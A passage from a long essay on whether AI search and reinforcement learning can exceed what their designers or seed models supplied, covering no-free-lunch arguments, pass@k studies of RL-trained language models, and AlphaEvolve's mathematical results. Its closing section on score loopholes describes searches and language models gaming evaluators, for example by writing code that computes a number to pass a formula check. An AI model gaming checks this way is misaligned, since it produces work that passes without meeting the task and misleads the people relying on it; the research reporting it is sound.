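Another argument is that a search can find things its makers didn't know, but only because of information someone built into it. This argument draws on the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates. On that average, a clever method is no more likely than a blind one to find a good candidate within a given number of tries.

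Olle Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, illustrates the no-free-lunch (NFL) theorem with a search for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack lying face down on a table. Finding the ace takes 26.5 cards on average, whatever order they are turned over in, because the cards already turned over give no clue to where it is. He thinks this "obvious" example captures nearly everything in the theorem.

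The argument became well known through a dispute about evolution. William Dembski used the theorems against Darwin in a 2002 book. He is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer. As Häggström explains Dembski's argument, blind search would never find a working genome among some 10^1,800,000,000 possible DNA sequences, and no other search, including natural selection, does better on average. Dembski concluded that if evolution nevertheless succeeded, an intelligence must have supplied the necessary information.

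Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, extended the argument to computing and gave it a measure. If blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted search succeeds with probability q, the assistance is worth

I₊ = log₂(q / p)

bits of "active information". Take a lock with five wheels of ten digits each, and allow eight tries. Blind search succeeds with probability 8/100,000. If the searcher knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the probability rises to 8/3,125. The hint is therefore worth log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Dembski and Marks conclude that describing evolutionary algorithms as "creators of novel information" is inappropriate, because the programmer supplied whatever made the search succeed. Dembski (2009), in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, announced the paper as support for intelligent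 design, and ID The Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), a podcast episode, shows that he still holds that searches only redistribute existing information. The argument's origin doesn't make it wrong, and it applies to AlphaZero as directly as to evolution.

It works well for one of their examples, modelled on a demonstration by the biologist Richard Dawkins. A program has to find the 28-character phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, using an alphabet of 27 characters. Random guessing would need about 10⁴⁰ attempts. If the program keeps every correct character and guesses only the others again, it has a better than 98 per cent chance of finishing within 200 rounds. But it can do this only because the programmer typed the phrase into the scoring function.

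AlphaZero's objective specifies only who has won a finished game, not which moves to play. Dembski and Marks can reply that they also count knowledge of a problem's structure, such as being able to hear a lock's tumblers click, as information. AlphaZero does exploit structure. Similar chess positions often call for similar plans, so what it learns in one game helps in the next. It would learn nothing if the winner of each final position were assigned at random.

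Häggström replies that such structure needs no designer. Averaging over all possible objectives amounts to choosing each candidate's score independently at random. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would then be as disastrous as assembling a new genome from scratch. Real changes of one letter are usually harmless, so real biology is nothing like the theorem's average. He explains this by noting that similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes the biologist Joe Felsenstein's version of the point, that ordinary physics makes fitness vary fairly smoothly because distant things interact only weakly. It also quotes an opponent who agrees and accepts that this smoothness would be a source of some active information. If physics can be a source of active information, then finding such information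 is not evidence of a designer's knowledge.

The computer scientist Thomas English, quoted in *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), replied differently. He argued that even if scores are random, 916 blind guesses have a 99.99 per cent chance of finding a candidate in the top 1 per cent, however many candidates there are. This is correct but often not much use, because the top 1 per cent can still be almost all failures, as it is with combinations for a lock.

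Dembski and Marks (2010) argue in *The Search for a Search* that finding a search method that suits the problem is itself a search, and no easier than the original one. But their calculation again assumes a uniform distribution, this time treating all search methods as equally likely. Häggström's objection applies here too, because scientists have to justify a uniform distribution like any other assumption about the world.

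Active information is defined by success, so any search that beats a single blind guess has some, regardless of where that information came from. Dembski and Marks count repeated guessing as a source. When success is rare, Q guesses add about log₂ Q bits, so 1,024 guesses add 10 bits even though the searcher has learned nothing about the problem beforehand. Running a computer for longer therefore adds information by their own measure, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it all came from the programmer.

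Critics are right that no method can succeed on every possible problem, and that engineers often build in more knowledge than they acknowledge, as Marcus complained about AlphaGo Zero. But most of the useful structure in Go follows from the rules, even though the people who made the rules didn't foresee it.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about which observer to measure information for, and no experiment will resolve that. Nothing that follows from the rules is new to an observer with unlimited computing power, but some of it can be new to people and computers, whose computing power is limited.

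Learnable structure also doesn't make something original. A row of cells under rule 54 produces plenty of it, and nobody thinks the row is creative. Epiplexity can't show who deserves credit for a result or whether people already knew it, so a program that rediscovered old opening theory could score as highly as one that replaced it.

Experiments could test whether self-play games contain more than the rules do for a learner with limited computing. Researchers could give two learners the rules of chess and the same computing budget, and give AlphaZero's games to only one of them. If that learner played better, the games would contain structure that the other couldn't work out within its budget. Repeating the comparison with larger budgets would show how much computing the games save, because the advantage should shrink as the other learner becomes able to generate equally good games itself.

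Researchers could test how much the designers contributed by running the unchanged learning program on thousands of machine-generated games that they had never seen. The program would fail on games where the winner is effectively random, as the no free lunch theorems predict. If it learned to play most of the others well, the designers' knowledge of particular games could hardly explain its success. If it succeeded only on games that resemble chess and Go, Dembski and Marks would have a much better case that the designers had supplied what it needed.

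## Whether reinforcement learning reaches solutions the seed model could not

For many open models, researchers have both the seed model and the version produced by reinforcement learning. They can test whether the seed model limits what reinforcement learning can reach by giving both models the same problems, allowing each many attempts, and looking for problems that only the reinforcement-learning version solves.

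### Seed models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion before and after reinforcement learning. On six sets of maths problems, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the seed models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in maths and science, the largest seed model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The same thing happened with programming tasks and with maths problems about images.

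In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms and found little difference between them. With all six, the trained model's first-attempt score was more than 40 points below the seed model's score with 256 attempts. Training therefore failed even to make the model reliable on many problems that the seed model could already solve with repeated attempts.

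They also measured how well the seed model predicted the trained model's solutions, using perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting each token was, on average, as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely ones. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the seed model, similar to that of the seed model's own more typical solutions. This fits the view that training only selects among the kinds of solution the seed model already produces, but the analysis covered just two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

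By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its seed model at every number of attempts. So the size of the network didn't set the limit in the other experiments. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't find new ways of reasoning for itself, and they suggest that better exploration or longer training might change this.

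### Right answers and right reasoning

Pass@k is the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, however the model got it. This matters when k is large. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked from these at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly at random, but a seed model could still narrow the gap with a trained one through lucky answers.

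*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper by Xumeng Wen and colleagues, proposes a stricter measure. It counts an attempt as a success only if both its intermediate steps and its answer are correct. Wen and colleagues report that, by this measure, reinforcement learning does extend what models can solve in both maths and programming. They also argue that rewarding answers alone can encourage correct reasoning.

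Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the seed model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the seed model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal, though six problems are very few. Yue and colleagues also found the reversal in programming tasks, where a solution must pass every unit test, which is hard to do by luck.

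Lucky answers can also distort training. In one experiment, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model repeatedly on a single problem. When given a geometry problem that required several steps, the model wrote only the answer, 40, and the verifier rewarded it. Training then strengthened the model's tendency to answer without working through the steps. Training on some of the hardest problems improved the model's results on other problems, but training on others made it worse than the seed model. When the model was trained on many problems at once, leaving out the hardest ones gave better results than using the full set.

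### Problems gained and lost

A model can learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others, and a pass@k score shows only the net change. Wu and colleagues therefore compared results problem by problem, counting a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the seed model did. They allowed 256 attempts per problem for the OLMo model below and between 1,024 and 16,384 for the others, depending on the test. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

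| Trained model (parameters in billions) | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Share of seed model's failures gained | Share of seed model's successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-v2 (1.5) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 (7) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Nemotron-1 (7) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron-1 (14) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus (14) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
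| OLMo-2 (1) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, so a result like ProRL's 48 gains against 175 losses shows a real decline. But the seed models had already solved most of the problems, which left far more to lose than to gain. Most of the models look better in relative terms, as the last two columns show. We can't tell from these figures how many of the gains are genuine, because a problem that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can be counted as solved or unsolved by chance.

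ProRL's developers designed it to show that longer training expands what a model can solve. They periodically reset the model used to measure and penalise drift, and took other steps to keep answers varied during training. They reported new abilities on puzzles that the seed model did badly on. The count by Wu and colleagues, which four of ProRL's developers also worked on, partly supports their claim. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead of the seed model at the largest number of attempts tested.

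On a different set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96 per cent at the first attempt and the seed model only 12 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both solved them all. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent at the first attempt and the seed model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30 per cent and the seed model 40 per cent. ProRL's seed model had learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so ProRL's successes don't show what a model trained only on human text can do, which is what the recombination charge is about.

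Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions, using the same 7-billion-parameter seed model and dataset. The number of problems solved within 256 attempts stayed the same or rose on all six test sets after imitation, but fell on four after reinforcement learning. On Minerva, reinforcement learning led at the first attempt, with 41 per cent of problems solved to imitation's 36, but imitation led within 256 attempts, by 67 per cent to 55.

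### Problems the seed model never solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its true success rate is 1 in 8, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But the training may still make the model favour the approach that worked and abandon others it needs for other problems. The problems with room for improvement are mostly those the model failed all eight times, and ordinary group-based training gets no learning signal from them.

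To see whether the losses were hiding gains from training, Chen and colleagues checked whether a model in training came to solve problems that the seed model had failed. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 maths problems, making 20 passes through the set. The seed model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of 976 other problems. After two passes, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the seed model could solve.

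Many of the gains rest on a single correct answer in 256 attempts. That is weak evidence, because if the model's success rate hadn't changed, a lone success would be as likely before training as after. Five successes after training and none before would be much stronger evidence, because with an unchanged success rate all five would come after training only about 3 per cent of the time. Only 3 of the 70 early gains met that standard, and with so many problems, chance could account for some of those too. But 68 of the 265 problems counted as solved at two or more successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which is harder to attribute to luck. The losses are better established, since the seed model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

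Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight. Their method penalizes wrong answers even when every attempt fails, which shifts probability to other answers. Pass@256 rose above the seed model's on the harder tests. When they trained only on problems that the model had already solved, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further the more reliably the model had solved them. So forgetting does seem to come largely from training on problems the model can already solve.

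This experiment doesn't show that the model learned from problems the seed model could not solve. A model with a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts would still fail all of its first eight attempts 93 per cent of the time, so many of the "failed" problems were only difficult. A refined version of the method matched or beat the seed model at 256 attempts on all four test sets. Its largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, but that test has 30 problems, so the difference is three problems from one training run.

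### Help from a teacher

A few worked solutions to hard problems can also help a model produce correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model first made 256 attempts at every training problem, to identify the problems near the limit of its ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, half just inside the limit and half just outside. The student model learned from these solutions, then practised on a wider range of problems by reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the cycle three times.

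The new training raised the models' scores at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the seed models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered them by half a point. The five seed models had 538 failures in total on the test problems, and the new training turned 226 of them into successes. The trained models had 350 failures, which implies that 38 were new. This ratio of gains to losses is far better than the one Wu and colleagues found.

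But the teacher's solutions came from outside the student, so the gains don't show what reinforcement learning can find by itself. The seed models' scores also look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 15 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, at the first attempt, while an older Qwen model without that distillation solved 50 per cent. Cai and colleagues' test conditions may therefore have suppressed abilities that some models already had, for example by leaving too little space to finish an answer. If so, part of the improvement came from the models adapting to those conditions.

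### Starting from zero

The problems in these studies resemble many in textbooks and on websites, which makes it hard to tell a new skill from an old one that the model rarely showed. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried to avoid this by adapting Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no solution in this language could have been in a model's training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

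Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family with 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures make an average success rate above about 1 in 4,000 unlikely. Ordinary training made no progress, and the researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a factory handled correctly. The partial scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with the rate of complete solutions still far below 1 per cent.

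At that point training switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The finished model solved the whole family of test puzzles. Researchers call such a sudden jump after a long plateau "grokking", a term first used for small networks that abruptly generalize after long training.

The plateau probably contained more successes than it appears to. The model made 768 attempts per step, 16 at each of 48 puzzles, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. Even if only one in 10,000 had succeeded, training would have had about 35 complete solutions to reinforce. Partial credit had taken the model from practically never succeeding to occasionally succeeding, and the final reward could then drive further improvement.

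This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond its seed model's effective support (what the seed model would produce in a realistic number of attempts). No teacher supplied a solution, and the trained model succeeded on puzzles it hadn't practised. The partial credit from the test tapes did provide information, but only about how well a factory worked, not how to build a better one. The strict support argument still holds, but it would not have helped anyone predict this result.

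A critic can reply that only the language was new. These factories work like finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of states as they process their input, and computer science textbooks explain how such a machine can recognize a sequence. The seed model's training data very probably covered them. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to apply a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language, which is a real skill but not a new idea.

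The method also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial scores rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with certain kinds of puzzles. Pattern-recognition puzzles prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, while equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not.

### Extending a method, combining methods, finding another

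*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a maths benchmark, separates three kinds of progress, inspired by Boden's account of creativity. The researchers trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 problems at a time.

In the exploratory tests, the model had to apply a method to harder versions of the training problems, such as counting the rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an 8-sided one. Training improved accuracy unevenly, by 53 points on new and harder logic puzzles but only 8 in geometry. It did little for much harder versions. On one arithmetic task, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3 per cent whether the model practised on the first two levels or the first four.

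The compositional tests required the model to combine two skills it had practised separately. For example, after learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, it had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved the model's performance on the separate skills, but seldom on problems that combined them.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a more encouraging result for programming. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate practice on features such as moving containers and gravity. The model's success rate on some combinations it had never practised rose from near zero to 60–70 per cent. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can often join two working parts, whereas combining two mathematical methods may take a further idea.

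The transformative tests looked like the training problems but called for a different approach. In one, the model had learned to work through cases to count the words that can be made from a few letters. The test problem was much easier to solve by counting too many words and then subtracting those that break the rules. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most of the maths tests, and the bouncing-ball study found the same for new kinds of motion. Training made the model worse at matrix problems, on which the seed model had done unusually well.

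This fits the view that reinforcement learning strengthens existing methods and doesn't invent new ones, but the tests are a poor measure of invention. Counting too many and subtracting the excess is a standard technique that was almost certainly in the seed model's training text, so a model could pass this test without inventing anything. The models had also been rewarded for the familiar approach throughout training. Their failure shows that narrow practice makes a model rigid, as *OMEGA* suggests for the matrix problems, but it doesn't show what a model would find if the familiar approach stopped earning rewards during training.

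### Changes inside the model

If training creates new skills, it should leave traces in a model's internal activity. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for these traces in 13 successive checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a solution contained a mistake.

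Bangera and Gupta scored the probe by how often it rated a flawed solution as more likely to be flawed than a sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the added-number mistakes, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, a range within the margin of error. To check the method, they used a second probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 on activity at the final answer but little better than chance on activity at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changes how the model delivers its answers but not its grasp of mistakes.

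The evidence for this is narrower than the title suggests. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps of training, so the experiment would have missed any earlier change, and Wen and colleagues report that reasoning improves early. At that checkpoint the model already solved 94.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, which left little room for improvement. The share later rose to 96.9 per cent, about three more of the 128 problems tested. The experiment also tested only the recognition of a planted arithmetic mistake, which is one of many skills a model might acquire.

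Bangera and Gupta cite work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that the internal patterns associated with reasoning already exist in seed models. On that account, training teaches a model when to reason rather than how to reason.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports larger internal changes, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features, many of which are interpretable. Training on easy problems strengthened features linked to basic calculation and direct answers, and weakened features linked to deliberate reasoning. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened both calculation and multi-step reasoning. Hard problems activated reasoning features, but this helped only when the model sometimes found a correct solution.

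These results show that training changes how a model works through a problem, which is evidence against the idea that it changes only the final output. They don't settle whether training creates new skills. The researchers tracked one shared set of features throughout training, which is a good method for measuring whether features grow stronger or weaker, but not for establishing that one has appeared for the first time. A new skill might also consist of old features working together in a new order, much as people learn to juggle with muscles they already have.

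### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts. ProRL's graph-colouring results would look like a dramatic new ability at one attempt but like no new ability at 2,048. On AIME 2025, one method that Chen and colleagues tested was ahead of the seed model at 128 attempts and level with it at 256. Yue and colleagues found that seed models moved ahead on AIME problems only at larger numbers of attempts.

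The format of the answer also matters, because a comparison that ignores it will exaggerate what training adds. Verifiers for maths usually check for the final answer in a particular place, so a seed model may solve a problem but be marked wrong for putting the answer somewhere else. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of the boxes a model had drawn around its results, the seed model's scores improved on every test. They think part of the early gain from reinforcement learning comes from learning to present answers properly.

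Studies also seem to disagree about longer training. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, going from 5 passes through the training problems to 20 barely raised first-attempt accuracy on two harder tests, from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. On the Manufactoria puzzles, stopping early would have missed the breakthrough. This is probably because the model could already solve most of the maths problems given enough attempts, so extra training mainly narrowed the range of solutions it tried, whereas it could not yet solve the Manufactoria puzzles at all. Averages over a mixed set of problems can hide such a breakthrough, because a small group of very hard problems has little effect on the total.

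These training experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their models' sizes. The training runs were small too; Chen and colleagues used a single machine with four graphics processors. A larger seed model fails on fewer problems, which leaves less to gain, but it also occasionally solves much harder ones, which gives training more to reward. Either side's results may therefore not hold for the largest systems. Trained models have since solved open mathematical problems, but without access to their seed models, outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

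### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would start with a seed model whose training text is public, as OLMo's is, and with new families of problems that range from easy to far beyond the model's ability. A proof checker or a thorough set of unit tests would judge the solutions, so that the model could not pass by guessing. Before any training, the researchers would teach the seed model the required answer format and search hard for the prompts that give its best results. They would then need about three million attempts, all of them failures, to be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below one in a million, though they could pool attempts across similar problems.

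One copy of the model would then train by reinforcement learning on some of the problems. A second copy would get the same compute but use it only to make more attempts and to imitate its own correct solutions. Some runs would give partial credit and others would not, to show how much the checker had contributed. The researchers would repeat every run several times, keep testing the models on the easier problems to detect forgetting, and do the experiment at several model sizes, including hundreds of billions of parameters.

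If the first copy reliably solved unpractised problems that both the seed model and the second copy still failed, reinforcement learning would, in practice, have passed the seed model's limit. If the second copy did just as well, the gains would have come from the seed model's own rare successes. In either case, the researchers would still have to search the training text for the methods behind the new solutions, because a model can pass its seed model's limit using an idea people wrote down long ago.

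## Where discoveries come from when a model proposes and a program selects

Evolutionary search can exceed a seed model's limit without training the model. Progress builds up in the stored candidates, so the model only has to supply the next improvement.

### Keeping small improvements

Suppose a finished program differs from the first attempt by ten improvements, and the model proposes each one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 once the previous ones are in place. The chance of getting all ten in a single attempt is

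(1/1,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

If a discovery requires ten improvements, and a model has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of proposing each, getting all ten in a single attempt would take about 30 trillion years on average at a billion attempts per second. If the model instead works on one improvement at a time and a program keeps each when it turns up, each takes 1,000 proposals on average, and all ten take about 10,000. This process is called cumulative selection, and evolution builds complicated organs the same way.

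The model's parameters stay the same throughout the search, but the prompt changes to include the improvements made so far, so the model starts from a better program each time. Given only the original task, the model would almost never write the finished program, but it can write each improvement when shown the program that came before. The seed model therefore limits the individual steps a search can take without limiting how far the search can get over many steps.

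The saving depends on every intermediate program scoring better than the one before. If the fourth improvement does nothing until the fifth is also present, the search discards the fourth and must find both in the same proposal, which happens about once in a million proposals. The average number of proposals needed then rises from 10,000 to 1,008,000. If the score stays at zero until all ten improvements are in place, the search keeps no partial progress and the chance of success is 10⁻³⁰ again.

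Users therefore put a lot of work into scores that reward partial progress. In *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) applied DeepMind's search system AlphaEvolve to three open problems. One asks whether a collection of vectors can always be arranged in a grid so that every column meets a certain condition. Complete solutions were so rare that he also gave credit for each additional valid column. He warns that without a graded score, a search tends to stall or exploit loopholes in the evaluator. Dembski and Marks would rightly count such a score as information from the programmer, though it doesn't specify how to get the next valid column.

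### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

DeepMind announced FunSearch in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao worked with two DeepMind researchers to test AlphaEvolve on a large set of problems. Their paper, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explains the method with a puzzle about graphs, which are dots joined by lines. The aim is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 dots without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. A search for such a graph would go as follows:

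1. The system stores a population of programs, starting with a few simple ones. Each program outputs a graph.
2. It puts some of the better programs, called parents, into a prompt with a description of the task and any advice from the user.
3. A language model writes a modified version of the parents' code, known as a mutation.
4. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs the new program and scores its graph by counting the lines and subtracting a penalty for forbidden shapes.
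5. The higher-scoring programs become parents in later rounds.

A traditional search would change the graph itself, one edge at a time, which takes far less computation than calling a language model. Searching among programs can still be worthwhile because many of the best graphs are orderly and have short descriptions in code, unlike the countless mediocre graphs where a traditional search might get stuck.

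For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues used a "search mode" in which the programs are themselves search methods. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best graph found so far, and its score is the score of the best graph it finds. A single call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Broad changes tend to work best early on and fine adjustments later, so several programs in sequence may have produced the final graph. In a separate "generalizer mode", one program must solve the problem at every size, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes.

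FunSearch varied a single function of 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples from a small language model, and a larger model did not improve its results. AlphaEvolve rewrites files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. It therefore seems to rely more on the model's proposals and less on selection than FunSearch did, although its prompts also contain more information.

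FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them in a line, chosen from a grid that is three points wide in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, from 1969.

DeepMind's original AlphaEvolve paper also tested the system without evolution, by repeatedly giving the model the starting program instead of improved descendants. Results on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem got worse. They also got worse when a small language model made all the proposals. These comparisons support the idea that selection and a capable model both matter, but they all used a language model, so they don't show how well random edits would have done.

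### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, most of which involve finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The researchers acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

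One experiment tested how much the language model matters by comparing two models on a fairly easy problem about functions. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token as the cheap one and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for less money, a few dollars in total. Runs that mixed the two sometimes did better than runs with expensive models alone, perhaps because the weaker model added variety. So selection can make up for a weak proposer on an easy problem, but it couldn't on a harder one about Nikodym sets, where the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

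Nikodym sets belong to finite geometry, where a plane has q² points and each line has q. A set of points is a Nikodym set if, for every point in the plane, some line through it lies entirely in the set, except perhaps for that point itself. The challenge is to make the set small by leaving out as many points as possible. When q is a square number, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points.

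AlphaEvolve's first attempt, without any hints, left out only about q × log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment but told the system that the better size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known result. If q is 10,201 (the square of 101) and we ignore constant factors, the first attempt would leave out roughly 94,000 points and the second more than a million.

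The hint didn't include any information about how to build the set. It may have kept the model from settling for weak approaches, as a chess player looks harder after learning that a position contains a forced win. But the better construction was already in the mathematical literature, so the hint may instead have helped the model recall that construction from its training data. Either way, the model could do more than the first search had shown. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports a similar effect with another model, GPT-5.2. Two amateurs found that it made little headway on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier.

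The question of memory also arises with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set that, apart from trivial changes of variable, was identical to a published one outside a three-dimensional subspace and fairly similar inside it. Nobody had given the system the paper, but the resemblance makes it a serious possibility that the paper was in the language model's pretraining data.

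The three-dimensional constructions are better evidence of something new. For a prime number p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one of them has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With p = 101, that is 266,501 of the 1,030,301 points in the space. The first two terms were already known and the improvement affects only the smallest one, so this is a refinement and not a breakthrough. DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think worked out proofs for constructions of this kind, and in one case AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

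Sometimes people improved on what the search found. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built promising Nikodym sets out of complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. Starting from these sets, the mathematicians substituted simpler surfaces, added some probabilistic ideas and got a better construction, which beat the previous record.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that one insightful piece of advice almost always led to significantly better results. They think its discoveries were "already within reach of current mathematics" and had been missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes a lot of time. They say AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

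These admirers of the system come close to making the recombination charge, but they are describing combinations of mathematical ideas, and many of those combinations were new. Their judgement is evidence against the claim that AlphaEvolve invents new methods, but it doesn't support the claim that the system rearranges existing answers.

### Loopholes in the score

A search raises the score whether or not the result is what the user wanted. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points. The search may then find a function that scores well but is invalid because it dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues encountered loopholes of this kind, and others that arose because they used cheap, unreliable language models as judges. Bérczi ran about ten separate experiments on each problem, partly to close loopholes between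 them.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, give an idea of how common such answers are. They set nine language models 113 problems, mostly unsolved, without any evolutionary search. Many of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate but can't express neatly. A program compares up to 20 digits of the answer with the true value, so a model can pass by writing code that calculates the number, without finding a formula. A second check flagged 50 answers that broke the rules in this or similar ways from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. Only six new solutions, across all the models, survived both checks and review by experts. (The second check relies on a language model, so the counts are approximate.)

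One of the six is a formula for an integral from physics whose value is about 1.77425. The models received at most five significant figures of any target value, yet the formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The formula is new, but the accompanying derivation again uses well-known results, in this case identities for elliptic integrals named after Landen and Legendre, who worked in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

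Loopholes complicate critics' claim that a search only draws out what its makers specified, because the makers wrote the faulty score but neither foresaw nor wanted the result. They also complicate the enthusiasts' case, because a program can get a higher score by finding a trick or by making a discovery. A person has to tell the two apart and then correct the evaluator, so the final scoring function often contains what people learned from earlier failures.

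### Open problems in 2026

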